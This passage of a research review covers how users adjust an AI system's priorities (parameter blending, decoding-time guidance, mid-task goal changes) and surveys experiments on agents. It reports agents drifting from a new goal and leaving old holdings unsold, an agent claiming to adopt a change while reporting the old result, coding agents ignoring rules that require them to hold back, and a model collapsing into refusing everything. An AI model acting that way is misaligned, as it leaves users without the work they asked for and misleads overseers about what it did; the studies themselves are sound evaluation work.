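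Control also weakens with more objectives. When He and colleagues trained MOC on harmlessness, helpfulness and humour together, Kendall's tau averaged 0.66 but was 0.51 for helpfulness. They also tested weights other than the eleven used in training, and the scores still followed the right order. These weights all lay between the training weights, so the test covered only interpolation.

### Blending the parameters of several models

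Alexandre Ramé and colleagues introduced *rewarded soups* in 2023. Developers start from one model and train a separate copy for each objective, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. When the user chooses weights, a program averages the copies' parameters, number by number:

θ(**w**) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + …

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two copies, and **w** contains the user's weights. Engineers often call a model's parameters "weights" too, but this report uses the word only for the importance of objectives. The result is a single ordinary model, which writes at normal speed.

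Little storage is needed if developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The program then only has to store and average the adapters. Three objectives need three adapters, whereas training a separate model for every weighting in steps of 0.1 would take 66 models.

However, a small change in a neural network's parameters can have a large or uneven effect on its output, so the model halfway between two others may not offer the best halfway compromise between their behaviours. He and colleagues also object that the training never improves the objectives jointly. In their tests, rewarded soups followed the order of the weights almost as well as MOC, with Kendall's tau at 1.00 and 0.96, but had a lower hypervolume, at 6.1 against 14.2 for humour and helpfulness and 8.9 against 10.2 for harmlessness and helpfulness.

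Extreme weights can produce models that few people would want. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) blended adapters for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and had another language model grade the answers for quality, safety and honesty. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which drops sharply if any one of them is low. With equal weights, rewarded soups scored 0.763. With all the weight on harmlessness, it scored 0.543, because safety was 0.998 but quality was only 0.408. The paper describes this as a collapse into refusing everything. It is also what someone who puts no weight on helpfulness has asked for, so it shows that the weights have a strong effect.

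### Adjusting the choice of tokens as the model writes

A third approach leaves the language model's parameters alone and changes its output probabilities. Carleton and colleagues do this with MAVIS, which uses a small *value model* for each objective. Given an unfinished answer, the value model estimates how well the finished answer will score. At each position, the program takes the language model's most probable next tokens, asks every value model to rate each one, and recalculates the probabilities:

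π(*a* | *s*; **λ**) ∝ π_ref(*a* | *s*) · exp( β Σ λₘ Qₘ(*s, a*) )

Here *s* is the text so far, *a* is a possible next token, and λₘ is the weight the user gives objective *m*. Qₘ is the value model's estimate for that objective, and β now controls how strongly the estimates change the model's choice.

Suppose the next token will begin either a direct answer, with probability 0.6, or a refusal, with probability 0.4. The direct answer has a value of 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, the refusal has the reverse, and β is 2. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, the probability of a direct answer rises to 0.83. If the user swaps the weights, it falls to 0.31. New weights take effect at the next token. A developer can add an objective by training one more value model, without changing the others.

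The value models are difficult to train because, if they learn only from the original model's text, they underrate good continuations that the original model rarely produces. Carleton and colleagues therefore let the guided system write new text, retrain the value models on it and repeat. With Llama-2-7B, this took four rounds for helpfulness, three for harmlessness and two for humour. They acknowledge that this process may take longer than training one copy of the language model per objective.

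MAVIS reached better trade-offs than rewarded soups, as scored by the reward models. With equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, a larger language model acting as judge preferred MAVIS's answers to those of rewarded soups in 67.5% of comparisons with the 7-billion-parameter model and 62% with one almost twice as large. But the researchers kept adding training rounds until MAVIS outscored the alternatives on the test prompts, which biases the results in its favour. The judge also preferred the answers of MOODPO, the prompt-based method, to those of MAVIS in 64.5% of comparisons with the smaller model, even though MOODPO responded poorly to changes in the weights.

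Swiss-Knife, built by Karmakar and colleagues, chooses whole steps of an answer instead of single tokens. A small model proposes seven ways to continue the text. Three adapters, one each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, score every candidate by how much more probable it is under the adapter than under the unmodified model. A program combines the scores using the user's weights, compares the candidates in a pairwise tournament, and picks one at random, favouring those that did well.

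Before combining the scores, the program rescales each adapter's scores for the seven candidates:

μ̂ᵢ = (μᵢ − mean of μ) / (standard deviation of μ)

Rescaling deals with the problem of units from the courier example. Without it, an adapter's influence depends on its weight multiplied by the spread of its scores. The harmlessness scores varied about six times as much as the honesty scores, so by the researchers' calculation, giving each adapter a weight of one third would leave honesty with less than a tenth of the influence. When they switched off the rescaling in a test on 60 prompts, the overall score fell from 0.741 to 0.524.

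Karmakar and colleagues compared six methods, and Swiss-Knife had the best overall score, 0.797 against 0.750 for the unmodified model. But changing the weights had almost no effect. Across seven weightings, Swiss-Knife's overall score varied by 0.028, while the unmodified model, which ignores the weights, varied by 0.030. With all the weight on honesty, Swiss-Knife's honesty grade was 0.649, lower than the 0.694 it reached under two mixed weightings. Karmakar and colleagues call this weak steering and say that the system can reach only a small range of trade-offs once all three adapters contribute. The random choice of a winning candidate at the end may add to the problem. With their settings, a candidate 1.5 standard deviations above average on both the tournament and adapter scores is only about three times as likely to win as one 1.5 standard deviations below average on both.

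Changing the weights takes almost no time, but generating text is slow. Swiss-Knife produces 2.13 tokens a second, compared with 24.5 for the unmodified model, so a 300-token answer takes about 140 seconds instead of 12.

### When two objectives do not need a trade-off

All these methods assume that the objectives conflict. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tested whether developers can find out before training. They used Multi-Objective Direct Preference Optimization (MODPO), which trains a separate model for each weighting. MODPO learns helpfulness directly from pairs of answers and uses a reward model only for the second objective. For each pair, training tries to raise

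z = (1/*w*) · ( β*d* − (1 − *w*)*m* )

The weight on helpfulness is *w*. *d* measures how far the model has moved towards the more helpful answer and away from the other one since training began. *m* is how much better the more helpful answer scores on the second objective. If that answer scores worse, *m* is negative and *z* is already high, so training pushes the model less towards it. *m* has more influence when *w* is smaller.

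Tsoi and Dönmez paired helpfulness with each of seven other objectives. Four came from HelpSteer, a dataset of answers rated by people, and three from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by the language model GPT-4. They trained the pair of helpfulness and verbosity twice, once to encourage longer answers and once to encourage shorter ones.

Two measurements were taken before training on any pair of objectives. The *conflict rate* is the share of answer pairs in which the two objectives favour different answers. The *score correlation*, calculated from the starting model's answers to 400 prompts, shows whether answers that score well on one objective also score well on the other. A low conflict rate and a high correlation should mean that one model can improve on both objectives.

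| Objective paired with helpfulness | Ratings by | Score correlation | Conflict rate | Weights on helpfulness at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | People | 0.98 | 3% | All five tested |
| Coherence | People | 0.91 | 7% | All five tested |
| Complexity | People | 0.10 | 20% | Two of five |
| Longer answers | People | −0.16 | 23% | Only 0.9 |
| Shorter answers | People | 0.16 | 77% | None |
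| Honesty | GPT-4 | 0.85 | 18% | None |
| Instruction-following | GPT-4 | 0.88 | 16% | None |
| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 0.81 | 19% | None |

The measurements were a good guide for the human-rated pairs. Correctness and helpfulness improved together at every weight. The model trained with a weight of only 0.1 on helpfulness scored highest on both, so a control for this pair would be pointless. Its helpfulness rose from 0.621 to 0.702 and its correctness from 0.636 to 0.706.

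Concision worked differently. The starting model's answers averaged 202 words and scored 0.621 on helpfulness. With a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness, answers averaged 41 words and the score fell to 0.573. With a weight of 0.8, they averaged 217 words and the score rose to 0.696. With a weight of 0.4, answers became much shorter and the score rose by 0.007. Tsoi and Dönmez do not count this as an improvement in both concision and helpfulness, apparently because the gain in the score was too small to distinguish from noise.

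### Why the prediction failed on AI-rated data

The three pairs rated by GPT-4 had high correlations and fairly low conflict rates, so scores on both objectives should have improved. Instead, every model scored worse on its second objective than the starting model did.

The trained models had started to write very long, repetitive answers. The starting model averaged 234 words, while some of the trained ones averaged over 900, and more than 95% of their answers repeated a sequence of four words. Tsoi and Dönmez had the same models answer again under a rule that blocked such repetition. The answers became 59% shorter on average, helpfulness scores rose by 0.137, and scores on the second objective rose by 0.125. The rule barely affected the models trained on human ratings.

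When repetition was blocked, average scores for honesty and instruction-following, and the paired helpfulness scores, were higher than the starting model's at every weight, but truthfulness still fell. Much of the apparent conflict therefore came from how the models wrote and did not show that the objectives were incompatible.

The experiment cannot show whether the answers improved or the reward model just gives repetition lower scores, because the rule also changed the answers' wording and content. Tsoi and Dönmez suggest that GPT-4's ratings depended more on length than the human ratings did. HelpSteer rates verbosity separately, which may help keep length out of its other ratings. Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that only an independent evaluator could settle the question.

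The same uncertainty affects the other experiments. He and colleagues and Carleton and colleagues used automatic reward models both to train their systems and to measure the results. Several of these reward models were built on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and most of the tests scored answers of at most 128 tokens. A system trained to score well on a reward model can learn that model's quirks, and the score will not show this. Such scores can also be narrow. In the MOC paper, a model with all the weight on helpfulness and none on humour answered a question about getting close to a crocodile by suggesting a slow approach.

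An outside judge does not fully solve the problem. Karmakar and colleagues excluded refusals from their safety grade because a model could otherwise score well by refusing everything. Even so, the method with the highest safety grade, 0.991, refused two thirds of the prompts. They used a single language model as judge and treat its grades for individual qualities as only indicative.

None of these experiments had people choose weights and say whether the answers matched what they wanted. The scores can show that raising a weight raises the corresponding measurement, but not that a user would notice or welcome the difference. Most of the language models were small and several years old, and larger ones may respond differently.

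### Reaching trade-offs that nobody trained

Tsoi and Dönmez also tested two ways to serve weights for which no model exists. They used helpfulness and harmlessness, an older model called Alpaca-7B, and MODPO models trained at weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 on helpfulness. For the weights in between, one method picks the *nearest* trained model. The other *merges* the adapters of the two neighbours:

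Θ = (1 − λ)Θ_lower + λΘ_upper

This is the same averaging as in rewarded soups, but between models that already balance both objectives to some degree. The researchers compared each result with a model trained directly at the target weight. They used one reward model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, where a lower harm score is better.

| Method | Average gap in helpfulness | Average gap in harm |
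|---|---|---|
| Nearest of six models | 1.06 | 2.32 |
| Nearest of three models | 2.01 | 2.79 |
| Merging two neighbours | 1.11 | 1.18 |

The trained models' helpfulness scores ranged from −2.2 to 8.5 and their harm scores from −2.4 to 13.2, so the average gaps from merging are about a tenth of the range or less. Gaps this small may be acceptable for adjusting a chatbot's tone, but not where the exact level of caution matters.

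Choosing the nearest model fails where a small change in the weight has a large effect. At a weight of 0.1, the program picked the model trained entirely on harmlessness, which had a harm score of −2.4, while the model trained directly at 0.1 scored 2.5. Almost a third of the total change in harm score occurred between weights of 0 and 0.1.

Merging also failed because every merged model scored between its two neighbours, while some directly trained models did not. At a weight of 0.9, the direct model scored 4.75 for helpfulness and the merged model scored 6.81. The direct model's score was below both the 0.8 model's 5.80 and the 8.48 of the model trained only on helpfulness. Helpfulness oddly fell when its weight rose from 0.8 to 0.9, and the researchers trained each model only once, so part of the gap could be random variation in the direct models used as the standard. Tsoi and Dönmez recommend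 training directly at a weight whenever the exact behaviour at that weight is important.

### Stating priorities in plain words

Organisations that use a commercial model over the internet usually can't use these methods themselves, because blending requires the model's parameters and MAVIS requires control over the probability of each token. They can instead write an instruction, such as "keep it short, and put accuracy before friendliness". An instruction requires no training and can name objectives that the developer never prepared for. But it has no numerical scale, so it's unclear how much friendliness the model should give up for accuracy. The model's earlier training also limits how much an instruction can change its behaviour.

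Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, tries to describe this limit. Suppose a company asks a model many times which of several options to choose. Under neutral wording, its recommendations have probabilities p₀. Different wording produces different probabilities, p. The behavioural feasible set for a scenario *x* contains every p that the model can realistically reach:

F(*x*) = { p : D_KL(p ‖ p₀) ≤ κ(*x*) }

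D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. κ(*x*) is a limit on how far the model can move, and it depends mainly on how the vendor trained the model. Park claims that a customer's instructions can move the model up to this limit but cannot raise it.

With two options, the budget needed to change which one the model usually recommends is at least

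−½ ln( 4p₀(1 − p₀) )

where p₀ is now the probability of the option it initially favours. This comes to 0.51 if the model chooses that option 90% of the time, 1.61 at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%. The more consistent the model is at the start, the harder it is to change its recommendation.

Nobody outside the vendor can observe the budget, so Park tested whether pressure changed the models' recommendations in 20 business dilemmas. In one, tests at a food company show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising. The company can continue production and monitor the levels, or stop and find the source. Park asked each model 50 times under neutral wording and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: from shareholders, from competitors and from a financial crisis. In the table, a reversal means that a model switched from mostly choosing the cautious or ethical option to mostly choosing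 the other one.

| Model | Scenarios in which it first favoured the cautious or ethical option | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (8.8%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25.0%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |

The two Llama versions give the most informative comparison because they differ only in the later training. That training made the model favour the cautious option more often and made its choice harder to change. The commercial models also differed. In dilemmas about the welfare of third parties, GPT-5 mini reversed its recommendation in 78% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 11%. Neither reversed any recommendation about physical safety or honesty. A company's choice of vendor therefore partly determines which trade-offs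 it can adjust.

Park concludes that better prompting cannot remove the constraint, but the experiment does not fully test this. The prompts described pressure, such as bankruptcy within months, and asked what to do. They did not tell the model to give cost more weight than safety, which is the closest equivalent of changing a weight. Park deliberately kept the prompts simple, so a detailed instruction might have had more effect. The untrained Llama started close to an even split, choosing the cautious option 58% of the time on average in the scenarios that counted. A small shift was enough to reverse its preference, which may reflect inconsistency more than a useful ability to adapt. A model that still recommends stopping a contaminated production line during a financial crisis may also be giving good advice.

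In their main comparisons, He, Carleton, Karmakar and their colleagues tested their systems against other specially trained or guided ones, but not against a model that had simply been given an instruction. A fairer test would give one model the same priorities first as numerical weights and then in words, and measure how closely its answers followed each.

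## What happens when priorities change in the middle of a task?

The methods in the previous two sections can change an agent's priorities almost immediately. But even if the new policy is the best one for the new weights, the agent has already done part of the task under the old priorities, and the two parts together can give a poor result.

Suppose the dispatcher runs schedule A, which scores 10 on delivery and 2 on energy over a full shift, and switches halfway through to schedule D, which scores 3 and 9. If half a shift on a schedule gives half its score, the total is 5 + 1.5 = 6.5 on delivery and 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 on energy. Schedule B would have scored higher on both over the full shift, with 8 and 6. Half a shift on A and half on B would total 9 and 4, and no single schedule beats that, because only A delivers more and it saves less energy.

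On the graph of delivery against energy, a day split between two schedules falls on the straight line between them. The line from A to D passes below B, so for any mix of A and D, some mix that includes B does better. A and B are neighbours on the upper edge of the graph, and no available option lies above the line between them.

Real shifts rarely divide this neatly, because D starts with the vans and batteries as A left them. The true total could be better or worse than (6.5, 5.5).

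Whether the switch to D is a mistake depends on why the weights changed. If the weight on delivery falls from 0.8 to 0.2 because the price of electricity jumps at noon, the morning's results count at the old weights and the afternoon's at the new ones. Switching from A to D then scores 4.2 + 3.9 = 8.1, while B all day scores 3.8 + 3.2 = 7.0. If the weight falls because the dispatcher decides at noon that energy should have mattered more all along, the weight of 0.2 applies to the whole day. Switching from A to D then scores 5.7, switching from A to B scores 5.0, and B all day would have scored 6.4. D is still the best choice for the afternoon, and the shortfall comes from the morning, which the agent can no longer change.

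Changing the weights during a run can also work better than keeping them fixed. In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a simulated exploration game, conditioned on the weights of three objectives: achievement, energy and safety. They then froze the policy and trained a second network to set the weights at every step, with long-term survival as its only goal. An agent in such a game may need to gather energy first and pursue achievements once it can no longer recharge. The changing weights outperformed all the fixed weights the researchers tried. However, a network rather than a person changed the weights, and the researchers built the game themselves.

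### Keeping account of what the agent has already earned

An agent that maximises a weighted sum can ignore its past score:

**w** · (earned + still to come) = **w** · earned + **w** · still to come

The first term is the same whatever the agent does next, so it cannot affect the choice when the preference is a weighted sum. With other kinds of preference, it can. For example, the dispatcher's rule might be "at least 4 on energy, then as many deliveries as possible". The table shows the day's total for each combination of morning and afternoon, with the best afternoon in bold.

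| Afternoon | After a morning on A | After a morning on B | After a morning on D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 2), breaks the rule | **(9, 4)** | **(6.5, 5.5)** |
| B | **(9, 4)** | (8, 6) | (5.5, 7.5) |
| C | (7.5, 4.5) | (6.5, 6.5) | (4, 8) |
| D | (6.5, 5.5) | (5.5, 7.5) | (3, 9) |

After half a shift on A, the agent should switch to B, but after half a shift on B or D, it should switch to A. Even if the vans, batteries and waiting parcels were identical at noon, the agent would need to know its *accrued return*, the score it has earned so far on each objective, to choose correctly. If it applied the rule to the afternoon alone, it would try to earn 4 points of energy in half a shift. Only D provides that, and after a morning on A, D would earn 2.5 fewer delivery points than B.

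This causes trouble for standard reinforcement learning, which relies on the *Bellman equation*. The equation breaks a long task into single steps by treating the value of a state as the next reward plus the value of the state that follows. Hayes and colleagues show why it fails for a rule *u* that is not a weighted sum:

max E[ *u*(earned + still to come) ] ≠ *u*(earned) + max E[ *u*(still to come) ]

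The usual remedy is to include the return earned so far in what the agent observes, so that its policy depends on both that return and the current state. The agent then has more combinations to learn. Hayes and colleagues credit D. J. White with showing in 1982 that such policies can dominate those that depend only on the current state. Reymond and colleagues' network, which takes a desired return as input, already works with the reward still to be earned. A dispatcher who wanted a total of (9, 4) after a morning on A would in effect be requesting (4, 3) from the afternoon.

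### Expected totals and single runs

Deliveries and traffic vary from day to day, so the dispatcher also has to decide whether the rule applies to the average or to each shift. Researchers distinguish two criteria:

Scalarised expected returns: *u*( E[ **r**₁ + γ**r**₂ + … ] )

Expected scalarised returns: E[ *u*( **r**₁ + γ**r**₂ + … ) ]

One criterion averages the scores across runs and then applies the rule for combining them. The other applies the rule to each run and then averages the results. Hayes and colleagues recommend the second when a person experiences only one outcome, such as a patient who receives a treatment once. If the rule is a weighted sum, both criteria select the same policies.

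The two criteria can disagree under the dispatcher's rule, *u*, which gives the delivery score if energy reaches 4 and zero otherwise. Suppose the company tosses a coin each morning to choose between A and B for the whole day. The average is (9, 4), which earns 9 under the first criterion, compared with 8 for using B every day. Under the second criterion, days on A earn nothing and days on B earn 8, so the coin toss earns an average of 4, half of what B would earn every day. If half a shift earns half the score, switching from A to B at noon gives (9, 4) each day and earns 9 under both criteria. A planned switch within a run can therefore achieve in every run a result that mixing whole runs achieves only on average.

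When every run has to meet the rule, the agent also has to adjust for luck. If bad traffic reduces the morning's energy score on A from 1 to 0.5, spending the whole afternoon on B brings the total to only 3.5, which breaks the rule. The agent would have to spend about a third of the afternoon on D to reach 4.

Algorithms for optimizing single runs are less developed than those for optimizing the average over many runs. In 2021, Hayes and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning researchers had largely neglected the single-run criterion, and that nobody had yet defined a coverage set for it, meaning a set of policies sufficient for every preference. Randomness also makes the average harder to optimize. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, by Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, examines methods that rely on Q-values. These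 methods have significant shortcomings when rewards or transitions are random. One reason is that the agents choose actions based only on their current state, while whether the average meets a target also depends on runs that turned out differently by chance.

### Steering towards a moving target

Some methods are designed for switching during a run. *Steering approaches to Pareto-optimal multiobjective reinforcement learning* (Vamplew, Issabekov and colleagues, 2017) presents two algorithms that combine simple policies into one that changes over time. In *Q-steering*, a person chooses a target point on the graph of possible results and can move it while the agent is running. The agent tracks the rewards it has earned and repeatedly picks, from a set of fixed policies, the one whose predicted rewards would bring its overall result closest to the target.

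The couriers' agent could apply a rule of this kind with A, B and D as its fixed policies. Suppose it has earned (5, 1) by running A all morning, and the dispatcher then sets a target of (8, 5) for the whole day. Running A for the rest of the day would bring the total to (10, 2), running B would bring it to (9, 4), and running D would bring it to (6.5, 5.5). B comes closest to the target, so the agent switches to B. Soon D's predicted total is closer, so the agent changes to D, and then back again. It ends the day near (7.8, 4.7), having spent slightly more than half the afternoon on B. If the dispatcher had wanted this balance from the start, the agent could have earned (8, 6) by running B all day.

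A target has an advantage over weights here, because the agent adjusts without further instructions when the results drift away from the target. But the person has to choose a target the agent can still reach, and fewer targets remain reachable as the shift goes on.

In the experiments, *Q-steering* and *w-steering* both did substantially better than following one fixed policy throughout. W-steering did worse than Q-steering when the agent had no information about which states recur during the task. Recurring states are natural places to change policy. *Conciliator Steering*, a later method, takes an order of priority from the user instead of a target, and it evaluates each run separately.

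### Irreversible steps, delays and frequent changes

Steering relies on the agent being able to make up later for what it did earlier, which isn't always possible. A reservoir operator who releases water in spring to reduce the risk of floods cannot get it back for the summer irrigation season, however much weight the farmers' needs are given in June. Similarly, the couriers have fewer choices in the afternoon if a van's battery is empty.

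If training kept the weights fixed within each run, a conditioned policy can also be unprepared for the state it is in when the weights change. Changing the weights during training runs would give it experience with such states. Hayes and colleagues argue that in military purchasing, where switching is expensive, a system should also behave optimally while it moves from one policy to another.

Delay also makes the result worse. Suppose the dispatcher needs an energy score of at least 4 and orders the switch from A to B at noon, halfway through an eight-hour shift, but the switch takes effect an hour later. Five hours on A and three on B score 9.25 on delivery and 3.5 on energy, which is too low. If the agent accounts for the delay, it can still reach 4 on energy by spending the last hour and twenty minutes on D. The delivery score is then about 8.4, compared with 9 for a prompt switch. The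 simulated truck from the earlier section has a short delay of this kind during each lane change.

Frequent changes can lose more than any one of them gains. If the dispatcher alternates hourly between A and D, the total is at best (6.5, 5.5). If each of the seven switches also wastes fifteen minutes while vans return and drivers reload, the total falls to about (5.1, 4.3).

Switching can also lose more than it gains when a weight hovers near a threshold. At a weight of 0.70 on delivery, A is worth 7.6 and B is worth 7.4 over a full shift. At 0.65, B is slightly ahead. The fifteen minutes lost in a switch reduce the total by about 0.23, more than the 0.2 gained by switching from B to A even with the whole shift ahead. A program can avoid pointless switches by comparing the gain over the remaining time with the loss from switching. The network that Liu and colleagues trained to set the weights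 learned fairly persistent preferences, so it did not change course at every step.

### How a new instruction reaches a language-model agent

An agent built on a language model works in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a web search or a file edit, and a program carries it out. The result is added to the text that the model reads before its next action, as is any instruction that arrives during the task.

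*KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes its developers' AI assistant for software engineering, which lets a user send a message to any running agent, including agents working in parallel on parts of one job. The program adds the message to the live task, and the agent takes it into account at the next "safe decision point", so the user does not have to restart the agent or wait for it to ask for permission. The developers expect people to use this when an agent has misunderstood a requirement, a new constraint emerges or a command is taking too long.

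Unlike a new weight, which replaces the old one in a formula, a new message is added to a text that still contains the old instruction and a record of everything the agent did to follow it. The model has to work out what the message overrides.

*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) proposes measuring an agent's *steerability* by comparing its actions before and after a user intervenes at a "control point". It argues that agents should identify when alternatives, trade-offs or commitments arise and let the user choose at those moments. This would help with irreversible steps, because the user would hear about a commitment before the agent made it. The paper describes current coding agents' support for steerability as weak.

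### Agents that adopt a new goal but keep the old holdings

Several experiments test whether language-model agents change course when their goal changes. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had models manage the investments of a fictional firm, Apex Capital. Each step represented a quarter of a year, in which the model could buy and sell shares. The system prompt, the standing instruction an operator writes at the start, gave the model a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. In the simulation, this goal was incompatible with maximising profit, so each purchase showed which goal the model was pursuing.

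In the *goal-switching* test, the system prompt told the model to pursue profit first and return to reducing emissions once the fund had reached a certain size. The researchers varied the length of the profit phase up to 64 steps and observed the ten steps that followed. They compared each run with one in which the model had pursued low emissions from the start, and calculated two scores from 0 to 1, where higher means more drift:

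- *Drift through action* measures how far the share of the budget going into low-emission stocks falls. If it is 80% in the comparison run and 60% in the test, the score is 0.2.
- *Drift through inaction* measures how much more of the final portfolio remains in stocks bought for profit. The prompt had told the model to sell high-emission stocks.

The four models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. All drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs and left only a few old holdings unsold in the hardest conditions. Across models, drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift through action. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, bought almost entirely the right stocks after the switch but kept more of the wrong ones after longer profit phases.

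This resembles the dispatcher's problem at noon. The agent's actions under the old goal still affect the result, so it has to deal with them as well as choose the right next action. The stocks were easier to deal with than a delivered parcel or an empty battery because the agent could sell them.

Arike and colleagues also tested possible causes of the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with equally long text made of one repeated token, the models drifted much less in most cases. When they replaced the model's own messages and tool calls with random strings but kept the user's messages, the models drifted more as the number of such examples grew. These results suggest that the models were continuing their earlier pattern of behaviour and that length alone was not the main problem. But most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant, and the researchers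 call the evidence suggestive.

The prompt announced this change of goal in advance, so the experiment tested whether a model would carry out a plan. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to a person changing their mind, using the same simulation with newer models. In this *goal-reversal* test, a model spent 15 steps maximising profit. The researchers then rewrote its system prompt to make low emissions the goal and ran it for ten more steps, while simulated stakeholders sent messages pressing it to return to profit. The researchers counted a model as having switched if its average drift from the profit goal was above 0.8 over those ten steps.

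The GPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash models reliably adopted the new goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched well when it could reason at length before acting. The researchers could not tell whether the failing models overlooked the new prompt or disregarded it because of their earlier actions. The test is also unusually hard in that the old goal was replaced without any announcement, whereas a person would normally mention the change. The model saw only an instruction to reduce emissions, followed by 15 quarters of its own trading for profit.

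Models also differed in how they responded when the change was announced. In a separate test, the system prompt told the model to pursue profit, and a user message directly after it told the model to pursue low emissions. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user. Either behaviour could be right, depending on who is entitled to change the goal. However, the same message could redirect an agent built on one company's model but not an agent built on another's.

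Menon and colleagues also had newer models take over a simulation from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. When the goal switched after a 32-step first phase, GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others identified the correct goal and put each quarter's new money into the right stocks but did not sell the old stocks, even though the prompt explicitly covered existing holdings. An agent that replaces a faulty one mid-task may therefore inherit its drift along with the unfinished work.

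The results were better in a second simulation, where the agent ordered an emergency department's queue. Most models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini. The agent was told to put insured patients first but faced pressure to treat the sickest first, so some of the remaining drift may reflect the models' values. Menon and colleagues suggest that the simpler task left less room for error. Old decisions also drop out of an emergency queue as patients leave, but they persist in an investment portfolio.

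### Customers and web users who change their requests

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tests customer service agents on 315 tasks in banking, air travel and retail. In each task, a language model plays a customer who moves through a fixed list of goals. For example, a bank customer may prove their identity, ask about recent transactions and then dispute one. The agent must use the company's software to help, and does not know when the goal will change. The table shows results on newly written tasks with goal changes.

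| Tasks | Model | Changes "recovered" | Task success | Repeated tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 92.2% | 59.5% | 13.5% |
| Airline | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.2% | 69.9% | 24.1% |
| Airline | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.6% | 40.0% | 14.5% |
| Retail | GPT-4o | 88.0% | 50.7% | 89.1% |
| Retail | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.5% | 79.6% | 65.4% |
| Retail | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.5% | 51.3% | 66.5% |

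An agent counts as having recovered if it acknowledges the new goal and does not transfer the customer to a human, even if it never achieves the goal. This is how GPT-4o can recover from more changes than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the airline tasks and still complete less of the work. Task success is a weighted average that gives credit for partial progress. Losing track also led agents to repeat calls at a high rate in retail, where they looked up the same information again within a few turns.

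These customers mostly moved on to a new request. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the user changes a request that the agent is already working on. They adapted 165 website tasks, such as finding a product or comparing travel times, and interrupted six models 60% of the way through. The new message added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a condition.

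When a requirement was added mid-task, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on about 55% of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 44% and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 38%. Three open-weight models succeeded on between 23% and 30%. Agents that adapted mostly did so within ten actions. The main comparison was with agents that never received the update, which almost always failed when the original request contained a mistake. This comparison shows that the models used the new information, but it does not separate the remaining failures caused by the interruption from those caused by the difficulty of the websites.

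Claude Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 5% with no interruptions to 42% with three, because each interruption supplied a missing part of the request. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate rose through the second interruption, then fell from 21.2% to 20.6% with the third, which may be chance. On between one and five of the 165 tasks per model, the agent failed after the user added a requirement but succeeded when it wasn't interrupted.

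An agent can accept a change without carrying it out. In one failed task, the user asked for the difference between walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University, then added that the journey should start at Randyland, an art site in Pittsburgh. The agent acknowledged this but left the old starting point in the map's form and reported the times for the old route. A successful agent changed the form, had the map recalculate the route and then answered. The unsold stocks in the investment simulation are another example of this failure.

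### Holding back and rebalancing

A change of priorities may require the agent to do less, or even to stop if safety becomes more important. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) suggests that agents find doing less harder than adding a step. The study tested four coding agents, including ones based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on software projects with rules about AI contributions. Some rules required an extra step, such as disclosing that an AI had helped. Others required the agent to contribute nothing or to leave a certain step to a human.

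Without help, none of the agents obeyed the rules that required holding back. They opened the file containing the policy in only 12 of 347 runs, so they often had no chance to know the rule. Quoting the rule to them raised disclosure to 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 76% for GPT-5.5, but it had little effect on whether agents held back. Only GPT-5.5 ever refused to contribute when the rules prohibited it, and it did so in just 10% of runs. No agent left the reserved step to a human, though each was tested in only nine or ten runs. These were standing rules, not changes made mid-task, so a direct order to stop might work better.

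The experiments with language-model agents mostly replaced one goal with another or supplied a missing detail. A dispatcher who writes "energy matters somewhat more this afternoon" is asking for a smaller change, but one that is harder to make because the agent has to decide how much delivery to give up. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of adjustment as an open research problem. It models an AI manager that divides a project among human and AI workers. The client's weights on cost, speed and quality are part of the project's state, and they can change over time without the manager fully observing them. In 20 simulated projects, managers based on GPT-5 could complete the goals, respect the constraints or finish quickly, but did not reliably do all three at once.

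## How do people tell the system what they want, and see what they will get?

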